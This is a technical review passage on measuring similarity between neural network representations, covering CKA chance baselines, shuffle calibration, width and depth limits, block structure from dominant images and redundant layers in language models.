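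Josse and Holmes describe a simulation in which Smilde and colleagues used a simpler correction that also removes the diagonals. Each table had only 20 rows but 100 columns. As the true correlation between the tables increased, the ordinary coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the corrected one ranged from 0 to 1.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, needed the unbiased estimator because their large networks' activations took up too much memory to handle all at once. They computed the overlaps on batches of 256 images and averaged them over the batches before dividing. With plain CKA, batches that small would have given unrelated layers of 1,024 units a score of about 0.8. The unbiased version converges to the value for the whole dataset, whatever the batch size.

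This correction works only for CKA and doesn't account for the search for the best layer pair. In a comparison of language and vision models, the highest unbiased CKA across layer pairs still rose with language ability (correlation 0.65). The trend disappeared only when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also calibrated for the search.

### Calibration by shuffling

The calibration procedure estimates the chance level directly from the activations, and it works for any similarity measure. For two models A and B, it runs as follows:

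1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and record the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in B's tables, using the same new order for all its layers. A's activations for a cat may now be opposite B's activations for a truck. Each table keeps its own variances and correlations, and so its effective dimension.
3. Compute the similarity of every layer pair again and record the highest score.
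4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, for example, 200 shuffled scores.
5. Sort these together with s. The threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order, which leaves at most 5% above it.
6. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below the threshold.

Rescaling turns a raw score of 0.60 into 0.20 if the threshold τ is 0.50, and into 0.55 if τ is 0.11. A perfect score of 1 stays the same. In the Gaussian example with a shared signal, τ is close to d/(n + d), and rescaling recovers the true similarity c almost exactly.

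The calibration should use the maximum over all layer pairs, because a separate threshold for each pair would by design let about 5% of unrelated pairs pass. With 144 pairs, around seven would pass, so the best of them would nearly always look like a real match. The layers must also share each new order, because shuffling them independently would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring layers and change how high the maximum tends to be.

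*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested the procedure on artificial data with known answers. To test the width effect, the researchers generated unrelated tables with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, drawing values from normal distributions and from others with more extreme values, and used 200 shuffles. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of columns to rows, while the calibrated score stayed at zero and the false-alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. When they added a shared signal, the procedure detected it more often as the signal got stronger. With 1,024 rows, calibrated CKA was also close to unbiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two corrections work so differently.

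The test of the depth effect used pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers. Each layer was an independent random table with eight times as many columns as rows. The highest raw CKA increased with the number of layers. Calibrating every layer pair separately did not prevent this increase, but calibrating the maximum itself kept it stable.

The shuffling takes little computation for CKA and neighbour overlap, because it only rearranges similarities or neighbour lists that are already computed. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. CCA-type measures and some others need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

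### Objections to calibration

A positive calibrated score rules out only that two representations are completely unrelated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, all 204 pairs of language and vision models passed this test, by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Two networks could pass because both separate indoor from outdoor scenes, even if they have little else in common. Shuffling is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as frames from a few videos, researchers have to shuffle within the groups or move whole groups together.

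Critics have mostly challenged the conclusion drawn from the calibrated scores that large models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that neighbour overlap on about 1,000 inputs is a coarse measure. With so few inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours may share only a broad category with it. The neighbour overlap that remains after calibration and the CKA trend that disappears could then reflect the same rough agreement. Koepke and colleagues also calculate that correcting for chance changes neighbour overlap by at most about 0.009 at this sample size, so calibration could hardly have removed a trend in it.

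*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration, with 500 shuffles, but objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways at once. CKA depends on how similar the inputs in every pair are, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest. To separate these differences, the researchers joined all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores the lengths of the shared links, and it also rose with model size after calibration. CKA's trend may therefore have disappeared because CKA depends on exact similarities, not because it covers all pairs. Neither criticism is a reason to go back to raw CKA.

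### Which studies are exposed?

Comparisons of large pretrained models are the most exposed to this bias. Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 inputs and reported the score of the most similar pair of layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated their experiment with widths from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For these widths, the Gaussian formula gives chance baselines from 0.16 to 0.89. The bias has little effect on neighbour overlap, the main measure Huh and colleagues used.

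Nguyen and colleagues avoided both problems by using the unbiased estimator and showing the scores for all layer pairs instead of only the highest. Their results can still depend heavily on a few extreme inputs, which is a separate weakness of CKA.

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA, a CCA-type measure, on a fixed sample of 128 filters. The fixed sample should have kept the chance level of similarity about the same for the narrowest and widest networks, apart from small shifts due to PWCCA's weights. Without it, using a CCA-type measure would normally be a serious concern in a study of width.

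Kornblith and colleagues used plain CKA in their width experiment and mentioned the unbiased estimator only in passing. Their 10,000 test images offer some protection, since chance alone would produce a score of 0.5 only if the layers had an effective dimension of about 5,000. In another of their small networks, two training runs shared only about 10 directions in the layer before the output, one for each class. Early layers are harder to judge. A first layer with 64 channels has 65,536 activations per CIFAR-10 image (64 at each of 1,024 positions). If all of them go into one row, the Gaussian formula gives a baseline of 0.87, although the real one must be much lower because activations at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated.

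Any remaining bias would exaggerate the rise in similarity with width. It could also help explain why similarity levelled off at smaller widths in early layers, which have many more positions than late layers and so more activations per channel. But it can't explain why narrow networks resembled each other more than they resembled the widest network. If the baseline rises with width, chance similarity is higher between a narrow and a wide layer than between two narrow ones, so the bias would make this difference smaller.

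Kornblith and colleagues' scores may therefore overstate the effect of width. But chance similarity is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because both Morcos and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues also found it when they kept the number of compared units fixed.

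## Why would width make representations agree?

Chance similarity probably doesn't explain the whole effect of width, so something about wide networks must also make their representations alike. The simplest candidate is averaging. Each unit in a layer contributes one term to the input-by-input similarity matrix from which linear CKA is computed. Random starting weights make these terms differ from run to run, but over many units the differences tend to cancel. For the same reason, the average height of a thousand people varies less from sample to sample than the average height of ten.

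### Averaging over units

A rough calculation suggests why. Dividing a layer's similarity matrix by the layer's number of units, N, turns it into an average of the units' contributions without changing CKA. Suppose each unit contributes S + E, where S is a matrix shared by all units in all runs and E is the unit's own deviation. Suppose also that the deviations are independent and average zero. Let r be the average of ||E||² divided by ||S||², which measures a single unit's noise relative to the shared signal.

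Averaging over N units leaves S as it is and divides the squared size of the noise by N, so each network's matrix has a squared size of about ||S||²(1 + r/N). When we multiply the matrices of two runs entry by entry and add up, the noise terms average zero because the runs are independent, and about ||S||² remains. Hence

CKA ≈ ||S||² / (||S||²(1 + r/N)) = 1/(1 + r/N).

Similarity is 0.5 when N = r, 0.9 when N = 9r and 0.99 when N = 99r. Most of the rise happens at small widths, which would explain why the curves flatten at large widths.

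We can estimate r if each unit's activations over the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance S. A unit with activations a then contributes aaᵀ, whose squared size averages (tr S)² + 2||S||², where tr S is the sum of the diagonal. Subtracting ||S||² for the signal and dividing by it gives

r = (tr S)² / ||S||² + 1.

The fraction is the effective dimension β of the infinitely wide layer. Reaching a CKA of 0.9 takes about 100 units if β is 10 and about 9,000 if β is 1,000.

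For unrelated random activations on n inputs, β is about n, and the formula becomes N/(N + n + 1), which is almost exactly the chance baseline for Gaussian tables. In that case, S contains only each input's similarity to itself. Averaging therefore explains why wide networks approach a common matrix, but it doesn't show whether that matrix contains anything they have learned.

The calculation also requires the units of every run to behave like independent draws from one population. Random starting weights ensure this before training, but training could undo it, because each unit's updates depend on the other units. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that in a wide network the activations of a layer's units remain roughly independent draws from a common distribution throughout training. The other units affect any one unit only through sums over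 whole layers, and in a wide network these sums are nearly the same in every run. How a unit changes during training then depends mainly on its own starting weights. Two runs therefore contain different samples from the same population, which also explains how their similarity matrices can agree when few individual units match.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) proves a similar result for a class of networks with random weights whose distribution can differ from layer to layer. As all the widths grow, each layer's similarity matrix converges to a fixed one, and the activations also converge after a rotation aligns them. It is an open problem whether ordinary training preserves the structure the proof needs. For one-layer networks with random weights, *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) predicts that the relative variance of a measured distance between representations falls roughly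 as 1/M + 1/N for M inputs and N units, and its simulations match this prediction. With few inputs, adding units therefore soon stops making the measurement more reliable.

### Learned features or random ones?

A similarity matrix shared by trained networks is much less interesting if they already shared it before training. This can happen, depending on how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width.

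In a network with one hidden layer of N units, the output is a weighted sum of the units' activations. In the neural tangent parameterisation, the output weights start at a size of about 1/√N, which keeps the sum of N random terms from growing with N. A training step changes each activation in proportion to the unit's output weight, so by about 1/√N. Each unit therefore shifts the output by about 1/√N · 1/√N = 1/N, and because the N shifts have the same sign, they add up to a change that doesn't shrink as N grows. But the similarity matrix averages over activations that have hardly changed. At infinite width it stays at its starting value, and training amounts to fitting the data with a fixed similarity function, or kernel. Yang and Hu call this a kernel limit.

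The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is designed to reach a feature-learning limit instead. In this example, it shrinks the starting output weights to about 1/N and makes the first layer's step size proportional to N. A step then changes each activation by about N · 1/N = 1, whatever the width.

| | Kernel limit | Feature-learning limit under μP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of an output weight | 1/√N | 1/N |
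| Step size for the first layer | fixed | proportional to N |
| Change in an activation after one step | about 1/√N | about the same at every width |
| Similarity matrix at infinite width | stays at its starting value | changes during training |

Yang and Hu also proved that a fully connected network with this general kind of scaling has either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both, provided that training neither diverges nor leaves the network unchanged in the infinite-width limit. The proof assumes particular smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with width. They also showed that whenever the last hidden layer's activations change in the limit, its similarity matrix changes too, so the features can't change only by rotating, a change that CKA would miss.

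Both limits predict that infinitely wide networks agree, but in the kernel limit they agree on a representation fixed by the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, so it would be the same for any training data. Only the feature-learning limit can explain agreement on learned features. Yang and Hu illustrated the difference with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, cities separated from states more clearly as width increased.

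Under kernel scaling, CKA could therefore rise with width because wider networks do less feature learning. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) expands the behaviour of a network under this scaling in powers of 1/N. The leading term contains no feature learning, which appears only in the finite-width corrections. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to check that training has changed the representations. Morcos and colleagues found that networks agree more after training on true labels than on shuffled ones, which is some evidence against it, because the labels would make no difference to the hidden layers in the kernel limit.

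Most large models don't use μP. Their developers usually scale the starting weights in a standard way and tune a single learning rate for each model size. Yang and Hu concluded that this rate must shrink as 1/N to keep a wide network stable, which leads to a kernel limit. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that the required scaling depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the learning rate can shrink as slowly as 1/√N. The network's raw outputs then grow without bound as width increases, but the loss depends on them only through probabilities between 0 and 1, so training remains stable. At this rate, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width. With squared error, the growing outputs directly affect the updates and training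 diverges. Ordinary language models can therefore have a feature-learning limit, so the averaging argument may apply to them.

### How wide is wide enough?

Vyas and colleagues tested whether μP networks of practical width are already close to their limit. Besides the rise in CKA on CIFAR-5M, they looked at the distribution of inputs to the units' nonlinear function. It was close to normal at the start of training and clearly not normal afterwards, but almost the same across widths. The averaging argument predicts this similarity for learned features, whereas a network in the kernel limit would have kept its starting distribution.

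The same held after 20 passes through CIFAR-10, when the networks were about 95% accurate. The last layer's similarity matrix had little structure before training, but networks of all widths developed similar structure as they trained. Transformers use attention matrices to determine how much each word draws on every other. In transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, these matrices also converged as width grew.

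The width needed for consistent loss ranged from about 128 on CIFAR-5M to about 4,000 on Wikitext-103. These widths apply to one pass through those two datasets and four passes through ImageNet with heavily altered images, and the Wikitext transformers had only four layers, so they aren't universal thresholds. But they are within the range of real models, since GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

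The scaling mattered a great deal. In another test, the researchers set up two families of CIFAR-10 networks so that they behaved identically at a width of 128, one using μP and the other kernel scaling. Beyond that width, the μP networks approached their limit quickly, while the kernel-scaled networks trained more slowly as they got wider. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) likewise reports that finite μP networks follow the infinite-width theory closely and kernel-scaled networks do not. It also reports that under either scaling, the similarity matrix remains substantially random when the width is only comparable to the number of training examples, which is a concern for large datasets.

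Agreement also weakened as training went on. On ImageNet and in language modelling, narrow and wide networks began with the same loss curves, but the narrower a network was, the sooner it fell behind. Vyas and colleagues explain how a small difference can grow, using a simple model in which the error on some part of the task shrinks as exp(−kt) after training time t, and a finite width N lowers the rate k by c/N. The narrow network's error is then exp(ct/N) times that of an infinitely wide one. If its error is 10% higher at some point, it will be about 2.6 times as high after ten times as long, even though the difference in rates hasn't changed. The error of a network ten times as wide would be only 10% higher by then. In this model, the width needed to stay near the infinite-width limit grows in proportion to training time.

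Reusing data caused larger differences. When networks of different widths trained repeatedly on ImageNet, their loss curves separated sharply after about five passes. On 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, some averages of narrow networks even did better than averages of wide ones. However, training losses close to zero can differ by a large factor and still be nearly equal in absolute terms, and in the experiment with 200,000 correctly labelled images, differences in test performance nearly vanished at large widths. The results show that behaviour stops being consistent across widths, but they leave open how much the hidden representations diverge, because these comparisons concern loss.

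### The bias of narrow width

Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks does not fully close the gap between them and a single wide network. The remaining gap is called the bias of narrower width, and it was larger on harder tasks. Adding more networks to the average hardly helped. On ImageNet, nearly all the benefit came from the first three.

Random starting weights make the similarity matrix of a network of width N vary by about 1/√N around its average. That average also differs from the infinite-width matrix, by about 1/N. One general reason is that each layer applies a nonlinear function to noisy activations, and the average output of a nonlinear function usually differs from its output at the average input. All networks of the same width share this shift, so averaging their matrices can't remove it.

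Vyas and colleagues studied how width affects learning using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that determines how an update for one input changes the outputs for the others. The kernel divides the error on a task into patterns, each of which shrinks at its own speed. In small networks learning a quadratic function, width hardly affected these speeds, but more of the task fell into slow patterns when the networks were narrow. The final kernels of narrow and wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-5M differed in the same way.

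In a hypothetical task, the squared error shrinks as exp(−2t) for a fast pattern and as exp(−0.2t) for a slow one. If the slow pattern accounts for 5% of a wide network's initial error and 15% of each narrow network's, then at t = 5 the wide network has 1.8% of its initial error left and the narrow ones have 5.5%. Averaging the narrow networks doesn't help, because all of them are slow on the same part of the task.

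A shared shift can also explain why Kornblith and colleagues found that narrow networks were more similar to each other than to the widest one. Noise alone would have the opposite effect, so the shift must have outweighed the noise in their narrow networks. The shift should matter less relative to the noise as width grows, because making a network 100 times as wide reduces the noise tenfold and the shift a hundredfold.

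These rates describe networks close to the limit. After longer training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss fell towards its limit as a task-dependent power of N, clearly different from the 1/N that the theory predicts. The formula for CKA relies on the same kind of approximation, so it is least reliable for narrow networks late in training.

### Does extra depth have a similar limit?

Without residual connections, depth counteracts the effect of averaging over width. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes how errors build up in random networks of finite width. Each layer passes on the deviations from the previous layer and adds a random error. If the deviations neither grow nor shrink and the layers' errors are independent, the total variance after L layers of width N is about L/N. By this rough estimate, a network ten times as deep would have to be ten times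 as wide for the same agreement.

A residual network can avoid this if each layer adds less to the residual stream as the number of layers grows. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that such networks behave as if they were infinitely wide once they are deep enough. When each of L layers contributes about 1/L of the total change, neighbouring layers receive nearly the same input. Their units then act like further draws from one population, so the averaging runs across layers as well as within them. If each layer has M hidden units, the distance from the limit after a fixed number of training steps is at most of the order of

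1/L + 1/√(LM).

The first term arises because the network takes L separate steps, while the limit follows a smooth path. The second term is sampling noise, for which the effective width is L × M. In Chizat's experiments, even networks with a single hidden unit per layer approached the limit as they became deeper.

M counts the units inside each layer, however, and Chizat held the dimension D of the residual stream fixed. In a transformer, D is what researchers normally call width. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let all three grow and found an error of the order of

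1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D.

If M and D grow together, the middle term becomes 1/√L, which widening the network doesn't reduce. The researchers fitted the last two terms to small 50-layer networks, where the first term was negligible. With their constants, the error for M = D = 1,000 is about 0.14. Doubling both widths lowers it only to 0.13 and takes about four times the parameters, while doubling the depth should lower it to 0.11 with twice the parameters. But this error is measured unit by unit, between networks with matched input weights. CKA is less strict because it ignores rotations and averages over units. Network outputs also average over units, and in the same experiments their error seemed to shrink faster, in proportion to D/(LM) rather than its square root.

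*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) proves that residual networks without nonlinear functions approach the same limit whether width or depth grows first, if each layer's contribution is scaled by 1/√L, where L is the depth. The proof needs gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Without clipping, networks still approach the limit with high probability, but rare ones have such extreme outputs that the average squared output after one training step grows without bound as depth increases. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) reports that in nonlinear residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, the gap from the limit shrank in line with 1/L + 1/N, where N is the width.

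Like μP, the choice between 1/L and 1/√L can affect whether a network's features change during training. When a layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, as in the feedforward layers of transformers, 1/√L scaling leads to what Chizat calls a lazy regime. Each layer's weights change too little, relative to their random starting values, to reshape the features inside it. With 1/L and suitable scaling for width, those features keep changing. The problem doesn't arise in the same way for the networks Yao and colleagues studied, which have only one weight matrix per layer.

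In these limits, a layer's representation depends on its depth as a fraction of the network's total depth. Layer 10 of 50 should therefore correspond to layer 20 of 100, which resembles the slanted line in heatmaps of networks with different depths. But the guarantees are weaker than for width. The bounds of Chaintron and colleagues hold for a fixed number of training steps and contain constants that grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps and examples. Ordinary residual networks also often lack a factor that shrinks with depth. When Yao and colleagues left out this factor and scaled only for width, their networks eventually overfitted as depth increased, for example at 16 layers. With the factor, both training and test performance improved with depth.

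## Why do many layers of a very wide or deep network look alike?

A network's size also affects how similar its layers are to one another. In a large enough image network, hundreds of consecutive layers can have nearly identical representations, as measured by linear CKA. In a heatmap of the similarity between each pair of layers, they form a bright square. Nguyen and colleagues called this square the block structure.

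Kornblith and colleagues had seen such a square in a 66-layer network without residual connections, which they built by repeating the layers of a smaller network eight times. Accuracy had fallen at that depth, so the square looked like a sign of too many layers. Their 62-layer residual network had no such square. Nguyen and colleagues found that large enough residual networks also develop one, and that it can appear without any loss of accuracy.

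### Capacity relative to data

Nguyen and colleagues trained two series of residual networks on CIFAR-10. In the first, they kept the standard width and used 32, 44, 56, 110 or 164 layers. In the second, they used 14, 20, 26 or 38 layers and multiplied the width by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10. They trained every network ten times from different random starts and computed CKA between all pairs of its layers on the test images.

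The heatmaps of small networks had only the fine grid that residual connections produce. As the networks became deeper or wider, a block appeared, mostly in the last two of their three stages of successively lower image resolution. At the standard width, a 44-layer network had no block and a 110-layer one did. At 38 layers, doubling the width produced no block, but multiplying it by ten did. Every run of the same large network had a block, but its size and position varied between runs.

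Test accuracy rose from 93.5% at 32 layers to 94.4% at 164. In 38-layer networks, it rose from 93.8% at the standard width to 95.7% at ten times that width. Wide networks also developed a block when the researchers removed the residual connections. They could not run this check on deep networks, which train poorly without those connections.

To test whether absolute size was responsible, the researchers trained the same networks on less of the data, keeping the classes in their original proportions. Blocks then appeared in narrow and shallow networks that had none when trained on all the images. A harder task had the opposite effect. Networks of standard width needed more layers to develop a block on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so the researchers added depths of 218 and 224. Whether a block appears therefore depends on the network's capacity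 relative to its data and task.

### One direction can determine the score

Since linear CKA depends heavily on the directions with the most variance, it can be near 1 even if two layers have little else in common. To put numbers on this, let λᵢ be the variance of one layer along its i-th principal component and μⱼ the variance of the other layer along its j-th. Let uᵢ and vⱼ list the inputs' positions along these components, scaled to length 1. Then

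CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)),

where ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the correlation between the two lists.

Suppose two layers each have eleven components. The first has a variance of 100, which is 91% of the total, and is the same in both layers. The other ten have a variance of 1 each and are uncorrelated with anything in the other layer. CKA's numerator is 100 · 100 = 10,000 and its denominator is 100² + 10 · 1² = 10,010, so CKA is 0.999 even though the layers share only one of their eleven components. If we remove the shared component from both layers, CKA is 0.

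The effect weakens quickly as the shared direction accounts for less of the total variance. CKA is 0.91 when that direction has a variance of 10, half of the total, and 0.38 when its variance is 2.5, a fifth of the total.

Three measurements show that real blocks work like the first example. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first principal component explains most of the variance in the layers inside a block, but not in other layers or in networks without a block. They also compared the first components of every pair of layers, and the heatmap had nearly the same bright square as the CKA heatmap. When they removed the first component from every layer, the square almost disappeared. In small networks, removing it made little difference.

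The layers inside a block therefore pass along one strong direction of variation. Their units still switch between zero and positive activations about as often as units elsewhere in the network, so each layer applies a nonlinear transformation rather than copying its input.

### Can the network do without these layers?

A shared direction could account for most of the variance while the layers still compute something important in the weaker directions. Nguyen and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways that don't depend on CKA.

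First, they trained a linear probe on every layer, the same kind of simple classifier that Kornblith and colleagues had used. The probes became steadily more accurate from layer to layer in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. Probes placed just before and just after each addition to the running sum also differed in accuracy, which suggests that the residual connections are largely responsible for preserving the representation.

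A probe can miss information that later layers need but that a simple classifier can't yet extract. The second test is better in this respect because it measures the accuracy of the network's own output. One at a time, starting from the end of each stage, the researchers deleted the groups of layers between successive additions but left the running sum intact. Deletions from the middle stage barely affected test accuracy in networks with a block, but lowered it more in networks without one. The size of the loss varied between runs and seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

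The block is probably not just an artefact of the measure, since these tests show that many of its layers contribute little to classifying the test images. But the plateau was clearest in the middle stage, so the block does not reliably show which layers can be deleted.

### A few images with a common background

The dominant direction is nearly the same in all the layers of a block, but it differs between training runs. That is odd if the direction reflects something about the data, because every run uses the same data. In a follow-up study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the direction to a small group of images.

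Most test images had small values along the first principal component of a layer's activations, but a separate group had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run of the 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. The same images dominated layers far apart in the block of similar layers, which explains why the first components of those layers were so similar. Networks trained on microscope images of tissue also had dominant images, which had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

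A small group of images can produce a large variance because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. If 100 of 10,000 images have an activation of 100 along some direction and the rest have 0, the variance along it is 0.01 · 0.99 · 100² = 99. So 1% of the images could account for almost all of the large variance in the worked example, even though the other 99% have the same activation along that direction.

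When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of images out of the CKA calculation, the block disappeared in all three tested runs of the 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The networks were unchanged, so the same layers can look nearly identical or quite different depending on whether a small part of the test set is included.

The researchers also tested whether background colour caused the large activations or was just something the dominant images shared. They filled an entire image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, a plain blue image produced even larger activations than the original photograph, while a plain white one produced much smaller activations. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the reverse, so the objects in the photographs were evidently not needed to produce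 large activations.

The block forms very early in training. In a 110-layer network, the first component accounted for most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20 of 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). But a stable heatmap is poor evidence that the representations have settled. When the researchers compared intermediate versions of the network with the final one, the layers inside the block remained quite different from their final state for much of training, and the dominant images kept changing. One image that dominated a 164-layer network at the end of training produced only weak activations at epochs 120 and 240.

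### Training without a block

If a block comes from background colours, varying the colours during training should weaken it. Nguyen and colleagues randomly removed colour channels and changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images, and the blocks did become fainter.

They also targeted the dominant direction itself. Let p be the share of a layer's variance along its first principal component. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss of

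α · max(p − 0.2, 0),

where α sets its strength. The penalty is zero until the first component exceeds 20% of the variance. This removed the block, and accuracy was the same or slightly better.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layers, standard width | 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 38 layers, 10 times the width | 6% of CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 81.4% |
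| 164 layers, standard width | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 38 layers, 10 times the width | CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 218 layers, standard width | CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| 38 layers, 10 times the width | CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Large networks can evidently classify these images just as well without a dominant direction. The penalty may also help in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, so the improvements don't prove that the block was harmful. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches during training, also eliminated the block. Starting from a network already trained on other data, or using batches of 16 images instead of 128, only reduced it.

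### Is CKA ruled by outliers?

If a few blue photographs can determine a CKA score computed on thousands of images, CKA may be unsuitable for comparing large networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this objection.

Take a layer's centred table, make a copy, and move a share ρ of the inputs in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. Everything else stays where it was. Davari and colleagues proved that as the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

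ρ/(1 − ρ) · ||m||²/s · √β.

Here m is the average original representation of the moved inputs, s is the average squared length of all the inputs' representations, and β is the layer's effective dimension. For a single image out of 10,000, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001. If that image's representation has average length and β is 10, the limit is 0.0003. The copy's score is then close to that of an unrelated layer, even though the copy is identical to the original for the other 9,999 images.

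A shift like this doesn't necessarily affect the network's output, because the next layer's weights can ignore the direction of the shift. In one test on a small CIFAR-10 network, the researchers moved the representations of a group of images in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA dropped almost to 0, although a single linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both the original and the shifted representations. Moving the representation of just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when it moved relatively far.

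Davari and colleagues then trained networks to produce heatmaps the researchers chose, including ones resembling a Christmas tree and a carrot, while preserving the networks' original outputs. A network with 85.9% accuracy still had 85.5% after they made all its layers similar by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them dissimilar. They also gave wider 34-layer residual networks almost the same heatmap as a network of standard width. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the standard width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

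These experiments prove that a heatmap does not determine what a network does, but they don't show that blocks in ordinary networks are illusory, because nobody trains ordinary networks to produce a particular heatmap. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that some of the shifts they studied may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures together.

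The evidence for the block also goes beyond CKA, since the very large activations and the results of the probes and deletions are visible without any similarity measure. Nguyen and colleagues also tried other versions of CKA, including one that ignores the length of each image's representation. The blocks were strongest with the linear version, but all the versions were sensitive to the dominant images, and none had large blocks once those images were removed.

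A high score between layers inside a block therefore means that they treat a few extreme images alike, and is little evidence of how they treat the rest. It is sensible to recompute the heatmap without the most extreme inputs and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Redundant layers in language models

The block experiments used large networks and small image datasets. Language models train on far more data, so their capacity relative to data is quite different, and Nguyen and colleagues cautioned that their results might not carry over. Many layers in deep language models do change the representation only slightly, but the causes seem partly different.

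Much of the evidence comes from deleting layers. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed many middle layers, and in some models up to half of the deeper layers, with limited loss of performance. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) notes that some retraining followed the largest cuts.

One explanation is the position of normalisation. In most current language models, each layer rescales its input to a standard size, computes an update and adds it to the residual stream. The update therefore stays about the same size even as the stream grows. Suppose that every update has length 1 and points in a direction unrelated to the stream. After ℓ updates, the stream would have length √ℓ, and the next update would turn it by an angle whose tangent is 1/√ℓ. This angle is 45° after one update, 18° after ten and 6° after a hundred. Later layers would then look more and more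 alike because each adds its update to a longer stream. Sun and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, call the result the curse of depth and argue that it leaves the deeper layers poorly trained.

This account predicts that the later layers should be the most dispensable, but not every experiment supports it. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from deep language models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. After the first layer, removing later layers did more damage than removing earlier ones, both in a model with the usual normalisation and in a redesigned one. Removing one layer is a different test from removing a long run of them, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The choice of text or task also matters. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, in which the layers that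 appeared redundant changed substantially with the objective used to identify them.

Similar layers need not be adjacent. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* found that the first three layers and the last nine of Qwen2.5-7B formed one group by CKA. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that similar layers are close together in some model families and spread across the network's depth in others.

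### Very large activations in language models

Language models may also have a counterpart to the dominant images, because some units have extreme activations, usually on particular tokens (the words or word pieces a model processes) or at particular positions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), which measures redundancy with CKA, reports that controlling for the first position, an obvious candidate, did not explain away the redundancy.

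In one model, by contrast, a single unit accounts for much of the similarity. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Stretches of more than 15 early layers were almost identical. One unit was highly active on all tokens, with activations up to five times those of the next largest outlier. When they left this unit out of the calculation, the similarity fell, but the layers were still more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model of nearly the same design.

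This only partly resembles the image networks, where a blue background strongly affects a few inputs. The unit in LLaDA is strongly active on every input. Conzelmann and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between a token's activations in two layers without first subtracting each unit's average, so a large constant activation makes the cosine high. Linear CKA would ignore a perfectly constant unit, and a heatmap made with it might look rather different.

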